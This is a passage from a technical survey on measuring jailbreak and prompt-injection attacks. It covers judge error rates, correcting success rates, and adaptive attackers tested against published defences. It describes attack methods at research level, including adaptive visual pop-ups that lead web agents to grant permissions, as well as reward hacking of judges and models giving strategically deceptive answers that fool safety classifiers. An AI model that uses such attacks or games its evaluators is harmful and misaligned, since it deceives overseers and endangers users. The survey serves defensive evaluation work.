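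Judges' mistakes cluster on particular requests. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try the same request many times, found that almost all the successes one judge recorded on the 20 hardest requests were false. The judge marked about 1.4% of the replies to those requests as successes, so a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce a false success for each request.

When a judge's errors cluster on a few goals, fewer goals get a false success for the same average error rate. With 25 replies per goal, a 2% error rate spread evenly would produce false successes on about 40% of goals. If the same average came from a 20% rate on one goal in ten and no errors elsewhere, only about 10% of goals would be affected. But these would probably be the goals that the target resists best, where a tester most needs a reliable answer.

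The results of Guo and colleagues on Claude 4 Sonnet limit how high the judge's false-positive rate could have been, if errors were spread evenly across replies. Before reinforcement learning, their attacker achieved 4% of goals in five attempts, measured with the same judge and rule. At a 2% false-positive rate, mistakes alone would have produced about ten times as many recorded successes. Even if all eight recorded successes were false, the rate would be only about 0.16%. Most of those replies were probably plain refusals, though, which are easy to judge. The trained attacker presumably draws more ambiguous replies, and the error rate on those could be much higher.

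### Error rates in recent human checks

Several studies from 2026 compared judges with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judging methods on 730 replies, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier on 596. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long attack conversations, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 labelled examples. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports on an ensemble of judges with the best balance of errors among the candidates tested.

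| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| JADES, the best method in Mu's comparison | 4–6% | 8–10% (calculated from the published scores) |
| HarmBench classifier, tested by Gao | 16% (calculated) | 3% |
| Judge in *ATTCK-R* | 12% | 15% |
| Three judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* | at most 7.6% in any subject area | 24% |
| Ensemble in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 38% | 16% |

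The table shows that judges' mistakes can make a measured attack success rate too high or too low. It can't be used to rank the judges, because the studies used different replies. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters can under-report attack success more than twentyfold because they classify compliant replies as evasive. A developer who uses a small judge to save money could therefore conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

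Errors in both directions can partly cancel, which makes a judge look better than it is. From its error rates of 12% and 15%, *ATTCK-R* calculates an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points in the success rate. By the formula above, the error is this small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 10%, the measured rate would be 19%, and if it were 90%, the measured rate would be 78%.

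A judge can also be accurate on one target and poor on another. In *MultiBreak*'s human check of multi-turn attacks, Llama Guard flagged 2.4% of harmless replies from Llama-3.1-8B but 60% of those from a small DeepSeek model. On the DeepSeek model, a judge from OpenAI flagged no harmless replies but agreed with people only 13% of the time, so it must have missed most of the harmful ones. The same scripts had a success rate of 83% on that model when Llama Guard judged them and 27% when an OpenAI judge did.

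Raw agreement can hide such problems. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *P*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *P*<sub>e</sub> that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Khandelwal's three judges agreed with one another 80% to 87% of the time, but their kappas were slightly below zero. A single label made up 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts, so the judges would have agreed about as often by chance.

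### The "coin flip" audit

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026). They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and five methods. The simplest method repeated the unaltered request. Another, Best-of-N, made small random changes to the text and tried up to 10,000 times.

A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people rated those it had flagged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The team rated 2,370 replies and hired people to rate another 4,272. When the team reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments, it agreed with 95% of their decisions on whether a reply was harmful.

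Four other judges then classified 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, and on average scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" could not fix this. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

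Combining the judges didn't help either. A majority vote of three judges that are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the judges in the audit tended to fail on the same replies. Three of them, with overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. For some requests, the panel was almost unanimous and usually wrong.

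These results seem to contradict Gao and Mu, who measured the HarmBench classifier's accuracy at 90% and 88%, probably mainly because people in the audit labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Suppose another judge is right on 950 of 1,000 replies, and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. If 45 of the other judge's 50 mistakes are among those 100, its accuracy on the flagged replies is only 55%. The audit therefore shows that judges are unreliable for checking the replies StrongREJECT flags, but it doesn't show that they are near chance on an ordinary mixture that includes many plain refusals. It also can't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

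None of the five attacks used a multi-turn conversation, so the audit is only indirect evidence about attackers like DialTree. The version of 17 March 2026 also has inconsistent figures. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, and the average accuracy as both 57% and 53%. It also counts 1,437 replies as harmful and gives their share as 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The 22% figure is probably right, because the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises. If so, people rejected more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags. The latest version is worth checking for exact figures.

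### Correcting a success rate

Schwinn and colleagues correct success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Gao recommends the same method and measured the HarmBench classifier's precision at 83.5%, which would lower a reported success rate of 60% to about 50%.

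This removes false positives but ignores missed successes. The full correction also divides by recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge catches:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Correcting for the harmful replies a judge misses makes little difference for the HarmBench classifier, which caught 97.4% of harmful replies. It matters far more for a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, for which Gao measured a precision of 94% and a recall of 17.4%. With that judge, a reported rate of 10% would become 9.4% after correcting for precision and 54% after also correcting for recall.

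Precision also depends on how often the target fails. A judge that catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% when half the replies are harmful, but 33% when only 5% are. Testers therefore need to measure precision again for each target and attacker.

Precision is also hard to apply to an attack success rate, because precision is measured per reply and the success rate counts goals. A goal with ten flagged replies is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, at least one would be right 71% of the time with five flags and 92% of the time with ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. This works less well where mistakes cluster, as on the hardest requests in *Escaping Alignment*,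 where ten flagged replies would probably all be false positives.

### When training finds the judge's mistakes

A fixed error rate is a poor guide to a reward model's accuracy, because the attacker changes the replies the model has to score. The design of the reward can make this worse. When Beutel and colleagues trained attackers to elicit unsafe content, they averaged the score for the goal with the score from a general content filter, so an attacker could get half the maximum reward just by triggering the filter. SEMA's reward avoids this by multiplying the harm score by alignment with the goal.

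An attacker may be able to exploit even a success criterion that a simple program can check. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker trained against StruQ, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data. The attacker could choose both the string that the target had to output and the message around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetition. This raised its score, but the increase was not evidence about how well the defence worked.

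Similar problems occur outside red-teaming. In training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a style check stopped this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, on medical and scientific questions. It trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and scored the results with a separate panel of judges. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong judge 92%. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The strong judge reduced this gap, but the panel still rejected a noticeable share of the improvements that the strong judge credited. The experiment suggests that a more accurate judge reduces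 reward hacking without eliminating it, although a red-teaming attacker might exploit its judge faster or slower than these models did.

### Credit for the wrong goal

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia report another kind of false success. They trained an attacker against guardrails for financial services. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply broke the policy the attacker was supposed to break.

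The team searched for attempts that the judge had marked as successful, but where its written explanation suggested that the target had misbehaved in some other way. One researcher compared each of the 274 replies they found with the goal and its success criterion, and in every case the attacker had not achieved the goal. The paper gives an invented example in which the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, but the reply reveals someone's contact details and contains no recipe. The target has made a serious mistake, but rewarding the attacker would reinforce behaviour that did not achieve the goal.

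The bank's scoring method already included a rule against crediting unrelated failures, so instructing the judge is evidently not enough to prevent this error. The 274 cases don't show how common the error is, because the team chose cases that looked suspicious and didn't report what share of all successes these were. Only one person reviewed them, so we also don't know how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

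The study also shows why agreement with an existing judge is a poor test of a new one. The bank trained a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts, and Laya's agreement with Opus rose from 52.7% to 92.3%. But a perfect copy of Opus would agree with it 100% of the time and repeat all 274 of its false successes. Another model, Jev, agreed with Opus only 80.3% of the time but rejected 223 (81.4%) of those false successes.

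A model that rejected everything would score 100% on those cases, so Jev's result has to be compared with how often it rejects successes in general. In the wider comparison, Jev rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited. It rejected the known mistakes at a much higher rate, so at least some of its disagreements with Opus were corrections. Training an attacker with Jev as the reward model would show whether these corrections improve the attacks, but the bank's researchers have not yet done this.

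### How well DialTree guards against these errors

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker could exploit its reward model. They compared four safety classifiers on requests from three public collections and chose HarmAug-Guard because it was fast and did well overall. It caught 98% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench but also flagged 27% of the harmless ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users, it flagged 7.2% of the harmless ones.

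This comparison tested how well the classifiers recognise harmful requests, but in DialTree the classifier scores replies. Its error rate in training may therefore have been higher or lower than 27%. The classifier also receives the goal, which is always harmful, so it might flag a refusal because of the goal alone. Guo and colleagues don't report a test for this.

Using GPT-4o as a separate test judge is a good precaution because an attacker that had only learned HarmAug-Guard's quirks would do badly in the final test. The precaution fails where both judges make the same mistakes, and the coin-flip audit suggests that judges share many. Counting only GPT-4o's top score should remove some borderline cases.

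In the guardrail experiment described earlier, DialTree still achieved 76.5% of goals on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard 3 in place. In each of these successes, GPT-4o gave the top harm score to a reply that Llama Guard had classified as safe. If Llama Guard was right about some of these replies, those successes were false and don't show that the attacker can evade the guardrail.

To check GPT-4o, three members of the team rated 132 replies from 30 conversations. The kappa between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.747, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. But kappa does not separate false positives from misses. Suppose the team gave the top score to 33 of the 132 replies:

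| GPT-4o's mistakes | Kappa | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the top score to 14 other replies | 0.75 | 14% |
| Withholds the top score from 11 of the 33 | 0.75 | 0% |

A harmless five-turn conversation would count as a success 53% of the time in the first case, if mistakes were independent, and never in the second. A table of human scores against GPT-4o's would show which case is closer to the truth. The raters had also developed the attack themselves. Replies within a conversation tend to be alike, so the sample provides less information than 132 unrelated replies would.

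It is also unclear whether GPT-4o compared each reply with the original goal. The published judging prompt takes the user's "query" as input, which Guo and colleagues use elsewhere to mean the attacker's latest message. If GPT-4o received only that message, a reply could get the top score even after the conversation had drifted to a different harmful subject, much as in the bank's 274 cases.

These doubts affect the exact success rates more than the finding that training worked. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 71% with the same judge, GPT-4o, and the same counting rule. Judging mistakes could explain most of that rise only if the attacker, which was trained with a different judge, had learned to draw out harmless replies that GPT-4o gives its top score. That seems unlikely, though it is quite possible that mistakes inflated the 71% by a smaller amount.

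### Answers that only look harmful

A judge can be right that the target complied even if the answer is useless. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge, and showed that many attacks with high reported success were "empty", meaning that the target didn't refuse but its answer had little content. Their judge gives a refusal zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are.

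Structured scoring seems to help. In Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT's rubric came second to JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Methods that give a single overall verdict did worse. This result is compatible with the coin-flip audit, in which people often rejected StrongREJECT's flags, because the audit tested a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, while Mu gave the rubric to a newer general-purpose model.

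An answer can also be specific, convincing and false. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose deceptive answers sound harmful enough to fool safety classifiers. A reward model that can't check the facts scores such an answer as highly as an accurate one, so the attacker may learn to elicit convincing but false answers.

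How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A false answer still shows that the target was willing to appear to comply, which is why the raters in the coin-flip audit counted instructions that would not work as harmful. If the tester wants to know whether the attack gives a criminal real help, false answers should count as failures, and an expert has to identify them. Automatic judges may be least accurate in the fields where experts are hardest to find. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity.

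### Better checks

For some goals, a program can check success directly. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker tries to make an AI agent misuse its tools. An attack counts as successful only if the agent made the specified tool calls or leaked a secret string. But the attacker also earns up to 1 point from a judge for a coherent strategy, as much as it earns for a successful attack. The success rate is therefore reliable, but the attacker could still raise its training reward by exploiting the judge.

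The bank uses rules to prevent other false successes. When the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector, it gets no credit if its message doesn't contain the data. It also gets no credit if the reply is empty or the verdict is unreadable, so a technical fault can't count as a successful attack.

Rules like these can't determine whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous. When a judge is needed, giving it records of what happened can help. In *SynChain* (2026), the judge received evidence of what an agent had done and agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 cases, and all four mistakes were false positives.

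Developers should also test the reward model before they train against it, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes. The test examples should include replies that a trained attacker has drawn from the target, since these may differ greatly from those in a public collection. Developers should set some of the examples aside and not use them to adjust the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on a small set of software projects matched human labels 80% of the time on that set, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

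For the final success rate, the most dependable remedy is human review of whole goals. For *RedDarwin* (2026), two people each checked 100 single replies and agreed with the judge 95% and 96% of the time. As the "any turn" rule shows, high agreement on single replies doesn't guarantee accuracy on goals with many replies. A tester can avoid this problem by sampling goals that the judge counted as successes and goals that it counted as failures, and having people read all the replies for each one. If *r* is the reported success rate, *P* the share of reported successes that people confirm and *M* the share of reported failures in which they find a success, then

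$$\text{true rate} = rP + (1-r)M$$

If people confirmed 85% of the reported successes on Claude 4 Sonnet and found a success in 5% of the reported failures, the success rate would fall from 71% to 62%. This calculation doesn't assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. DialTree needed an average of 2.79 queries per goal on ten of its targets, so 200 goals produce about 560 replies per target, which a small team could read in full.

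The same method could show whether an attacker is hacking its reward. Researchers would save its conversations at several points in training and have people review them without knowing the judge's verdicts. Reviewing about 100 reported successes from each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *P* from 90% to 75% at the 5% significance level. The reviewers would also need to read reported failures, in case the judge was becoming stricter or more lenient overall. Training a second attacker with a different reward model, but the same goals, target and number of conversations, would show how much of the problem comes from the judge. If *P* fell while the reward kept rising, the attacker would be learning to fool the judge, and further training would make its results less useful. A steady *P* would mean the mistakes were ordinary measurement error, which a tester can correct.

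## Testing finished defences with attackers that adapt

Even a success rate checked by hand describes only the attacks in the test. Developers often test a new defence on a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that predate the defence. A low score may mean that the target has become safer in general, or only that it now recognises those attacks. To find out which, a tester needs an adaptive attacker, one tuned or retrained against that defence.

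*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". Machine learning researchers usually mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, while security researchers usually mean that it keeps querying the target and revising its attack. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the defended model is adaptive in the second sense. It is also adaptive in the first sense if its instructions describe the defence.

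### The precedent from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers ran into this problem in the 2010s. An attacker could change an image slightly and make the classifier mislabel it, so researchers trained classifiers on altered images. *The Attacker Moves Second* recalls that training on weak or precomputed attacks quickly failed once attackers adapted. What gave some robustness was training on attacks optimised inside the loop, against the classifier's current weights:

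$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *L* is the classifier's error on image *x* with true label *y*, δ is the attacker's change, and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The trainer has to solve the inner maximum again whenever the weights θ change. Training on a fixed list instead uses attacks that were strong against some earlier θ. Even the better method made the classifier robust only to attacks within Δ.

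For images, an algorithm that needs little compute searches Δ well enough to break most weak defences. Automated attacks on language models are slower, need more tuning and often do worse than expert humans. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one on an image classifier.

### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions released *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tests 12 published defences. Three rely on extra prompting, three on training, four on filters and two on a check hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

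The team used four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning with GRPO, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human red-teaming. They chose whichever they expected to work best on each defence. The GRPO attacker ran 32 sessions per test case, with five rounds in each session to propose a text, read the result and try again. The rounds were repeated attempts at the same test case, with memory of earlier attempts, rather than turns in a conversation.

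The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. The team checked the successes by hand, so false positives of the kind described in the previous section should explain little of this result.

The trained defences did no better than the others. MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data the model reads. Its developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time, but the genetic search reached 96%. The GRPO attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench goals against Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal activity when it processes harmful content. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a result by Schwinn and Geisler, who also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making three changes to an attack from its original evaluation.

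The two MetaSecAlign figures come from different tests, but the team also ran a fixed attack themselves:

| Target | Fixed attack | Genetic search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign, built on the same model | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The defence lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points against the fixed attack and by 4 against the search. Results for GPT-5 Mini, a commercial model from 2025, show the limits of static tests even more clearly. The fixed attack never succeeded on it, with or without any of seven added defences, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence.

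These results are limited because ten of the 12 defences were tested on prompt injection and only two, Circuit Breakers and a prompting method, on requests for forbidden content. The two problems differ because a model can refuse a forbidden request, while an agent that meets an injection has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the data around it. The nearest evidence for conversations is the human red-teaming by Li and colleagues described at the start.

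The team also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and followed each defence's own benchmark where they could, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack is bound to fail against them in most scenarios. Such systems work for fewer tasks, but without them the 12 defences don't represent every possible design.

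### People against automated search

The human red-teaming was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in every one of 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of being solved by a new run, three independent runs would solve 97% of them. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, but restarts would probably narrow the gap. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75% and the other two did worse than the search. One expert therefore did roughly as well as one automated run, and the humans' advantage came from having many different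 people.

The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. On five of six models, this share was higher with a filter called PromptGuard than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. Participants differed in skill and effort, and some challenges probably attracted better participants.

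### An attacker retrained for each defence

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, come closer to the test this problem needs. They defended five open reasoning models and trained a GRPO attacker from scratch against each defended version.

Both of their defences teach a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version of the same request. Output training makes the model imitate the answer that the original model gives to the plain request. Activation training works on the model's internal state just before it starts to answer, and minimises

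$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(\text{disguised})_{\ell,t}-h_{0}(\text{plain})_{\ell,t}\right\rVert^2$$

where *h*<sub>θ</sub> is the activity of the model in training, *h*<sub>0</sub> that of the frozen original, ℓ runs over the layers, and *t* runs over the last few tokens that the two prompts have in common, typically about six. For prompt injection, the "disguised" version is the same task with an injection added.

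In the prompt-injection test, the attacker had to make the target begin its reply with a particular word, which a program can check. It had eight attempts at each of 108 unseen cases. In each defence column below, the first figure is the success rate of fixed attacks and the second that of the retrained attacker:

| Target | Undefended, trained attacker | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
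| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0.2% → 63% | 1% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 0.7% → 59.3% | 2.5% → 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 2% → 96.3% | 3.1% → 98.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 39.3% → 37% | 27.6% → 57.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 34.2% → 49.5% | 17.8% → 42.6% |

On the first three models, a static test would have suggested that both defences had almost solved the problem. Allowing eight attempts explains only a small part of the rise in attack success. If every fixed attack on Qwen3-8B had an independent 0.7% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 5.5% of the time, far below 59.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a static test would also have led to choosing the wrong defence, because activation training holds up better than output training against the retrained attacker but worse against the fixed attacks.

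Requests for forbidden content gave a more encouraging picture:

| Target | Undefended, trained attacker | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.4% → 14% | 51% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11.2% → 33% | 14.3% → 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 15.3% |

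Activation training held the retrained attacker's success rate to 0% or 1% on three models, even with 40 attempts per goal. This is some of the best evidence that a trained defence can withstand an attacker trained against it, but the attacker was trained on only 15 goals and about 1,800 replies from the target, compared with 19,200 replies for the injection attacker and up to 1.7 million for DialTree by the estimate given earlier. On Qwen3-1.7B with output training, the retrained attacker did worse than the fixed attacks (36% against 51%). It could have matched the fixed attacks by copying them, so it was clearly far from the best possible attacker.

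Training from scratch against a strong defence may also leave GRPO with too few successes to learn from. Shah and colleagues reward partial compliance, which helps, but on four of the five models with activation training, their attackers achieved none of the 15 goals they were trained on. This 0% success rate could mean either that the defence is very strong or that training never got started. Starting from an attacker that already beats the undefended model would make the result easier to interpret.

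Errors by the judge cast less doubt on the 0% success rates than on the higher ones. Shah and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT both as the reward model and for the final score, and in the coin-flip audit people often disagreed when StrongREJECT flagged a reply. Some of the recorded successes may therefore be false, but a 0% rate could be wrong only if the judge missed real successes.

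Activation training against forbidden requests also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points. A test that only measures resistance to attacks would miss this drop, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a test.

### Other defences that held up in 2026

PIPETTE, the defence by He and colleagues from November 2026, protects agents against prompt injection. It first trains an attacker with an extra reward for new kinds of attack, then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. He and colleagues tested the finished agents with two search methods that had up to about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The stronger method, another genetic search, gave these success rates:

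| Target | Before PIPETTE | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (MetaSecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10% |

The reductions on the last two models are large enough to take seriously even with 40 tasks. The exact rates are less certain, since four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 23%.

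The attacker's strength is the bigger question. The attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model whose instructions did not mention PIPETTE. It reached a 12.5% success rate against an 8B version of MetaSecAlign, while the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached 96% against a 70B version. Part of that gap must come from the smaller target, which often failed at ordinary tasks and may also have failed to carry out injected ones. The smaller attacker may explain some of it too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the success rates.

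They also warn against judging an attacker only by how often it succeeds. Of two earlier GRPO attackers, one broke 69% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and the other 33%. After reinforcement learning on the more successful attacker's examples, the defended model still failed on 47.5% of test tasks under the worst of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on the other's. They suspect that the more successful attacker had mostly reused a few strategies. The evidence for a general pattern is weak. Training on the less successful attacker's examples also gave better results in two of three other comparisons, but each of these differed by only one or two tasks out of 40.

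Two other defences did well in tests based on GCG, the method that searches for strings of text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. Adaptive attacks on Llama 2 both succeeded and escaped detection at most 19% of the time, compared with an average of 74% for earlier defences. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts this activity while the model runs. An adaptive version of GCG raised the attack success rate from 7.1% to 12.55%, still far below the undefended model's 63.34%. These attackers had the advantage of optimising against the defence directly. But Claude 4 Sonnet resisted standard GCG but not DialTree, so a defence that resists GCG may still fail against an attacker that writes fluent messages and adjusts to replies.

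*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a softer text defence with a proof that untrusted text cannot authorise an action. The text defence became somewhat weaker under adaptive attack, but no attacker got past the proved boundary. In the attacks that succeeded, the model changed its task or format, for example by writing a haiku, but never gained new authority. This approach works well when the harm comes from an action that a program can block. It helps less when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, because the harm is then in the text itself.

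Static testing is still used. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests its defence, which rewrites prompts before they reach the target, only against fixed attacks. The paper explicitly makes no claim about attackers that know the defence's rules.

### New attacks and adapted attacks

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how easily a tester can confuse an adapted attack with one that is merely new. The team built web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups that lead an agent to download a file, enter a password or grant a permission. They tested 11 defences on agents that read both screenshots and page code, and 10 on agents that use only screenshots. For each page and defence, a language model had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up using feedback from the defence. This attacker worked from instructions, without reinforcement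 learning.

The adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. That sounds like strong evidence for adaptive testing, but the original fixed pages had already succeeded 81% of the time on average against the first group of defences and 78% against the second. Adaptation made a large difference in only a few cases:

| Defence and type of agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
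|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshots and code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-context defence, screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Most of the other defences failed because the pages were unlike the attacks their designers had prepared for. The clearest example is WARD, a detector trained against an attacker, with each improving in turn. *WARD* (2026) reports that it remained robust against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that its larger version stopped every attack in an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. On the new fixed pages, the attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 89.3% with no defence. Adaptive training had apparently prepared WARD for variations on familiar attacks but not for an unfamiliar attack, even one that did not adapt.

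Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger WARD detector on their own pages. The attack success rate on the fixed pages fell to 0%, but for agents that read page code, the detector's false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. They report no new adaptive attack against the retrained detector, so the 0% again comes from a static test.

After the search chose a page, the researchers ran it three more times and counted only those runs, so a lucky success during the search could not inflate the final rate. This step would be useful in other studies.

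### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Locks and spam filters fail against determined attackers, but people still use them because they deter the rest. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly accepts this, calling detectors a useful but limited layer against unsophisticated attacks. But it rejects the idea that a defence is secure if an attacker can break it in a day on ordinary hardware.

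The data on MetaSecAlign suggest that both views are right, in different settings. With the defence, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. If every query had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 4.8% without the defence and 1.9% with it. An attacker limited to ten queries would then succeed 39% of the time without the defence and 17% with it. With 100 queries, these figures would rise to 99% and 85%. The figures are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from earlier queries, but they show that a defence like this helps far more when the provider can also limit repeated attempts.

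Real attackers may also get less feedback than the ones in these tests. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page often never finds out whether an agent obeyed it. But attackers can practise on other agents. When Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them on two others with the same defences, the pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average, with no further search. Limiting queries to the real target therefore does little to stop an attacker who has access to a similar agent.

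The median can understate how many queries an attack needs, because *The Attacker Moves Second* calculates it only from scenarios where the search succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini with a prompting defence called Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5 queries. But the search failed in 53% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800.

### A procedure for testing a finished defence

A better test would measure the attacker's strength and the effect of adaptation separately. It could proceed as follows:

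1. Freeze the defender, including its instructions, filters and thresholds. If developers patch it during the test, the result no longer describes any single system.
2. Train an attacker against the undefended version of the target, then try it on an older defence known to be weak. If it fails there, a low success rate on the new defence means little.
3. Run three attacks on the frozen defender: a static test set, the attacker from step 2 without further training, and a copy of that attacker retrained against the defender. The last comparison shows how much adaptation adds.
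4. Repeat the retraining with at least five random seeds and with several budgets, for example 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 replies from the target. Choose the best attacker on one set of goals and measure it on another.
5. Have people read the successes and a sample of the failures, without telling them which attacker produced each one.
6. Give human red-teamers a description of the defence, the same goals and a fixed number of queries. Record each person's results as well as the group's.
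7. Plot the share of goals achieved against the number of queries, keeping goals that nobody achieved in the total. Report the queries used in training separately.
8. Measure how often the defended model refuses harmless requests or fails at ordinary tasks.

An attacker retrained to test a defence against multi-turn attacks should hold real conversations with the target. The GRPO attackers described in this section revised separate attempts instead, so their failures are weak evidence that a defence can withstand gradual persuasion.

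If an attacker fails on all of about 300 goals, its success rate on similar goals is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A better attacker might still succeed, so the curve from step 7 and the budgets in step 4 matter more than a single figure. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the developer does not yet know how strong the defence is. If it levels off near zero for every seed, and informed people do no better, the developer has good evidence that the defence works against more than the attacks it was built for.

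## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

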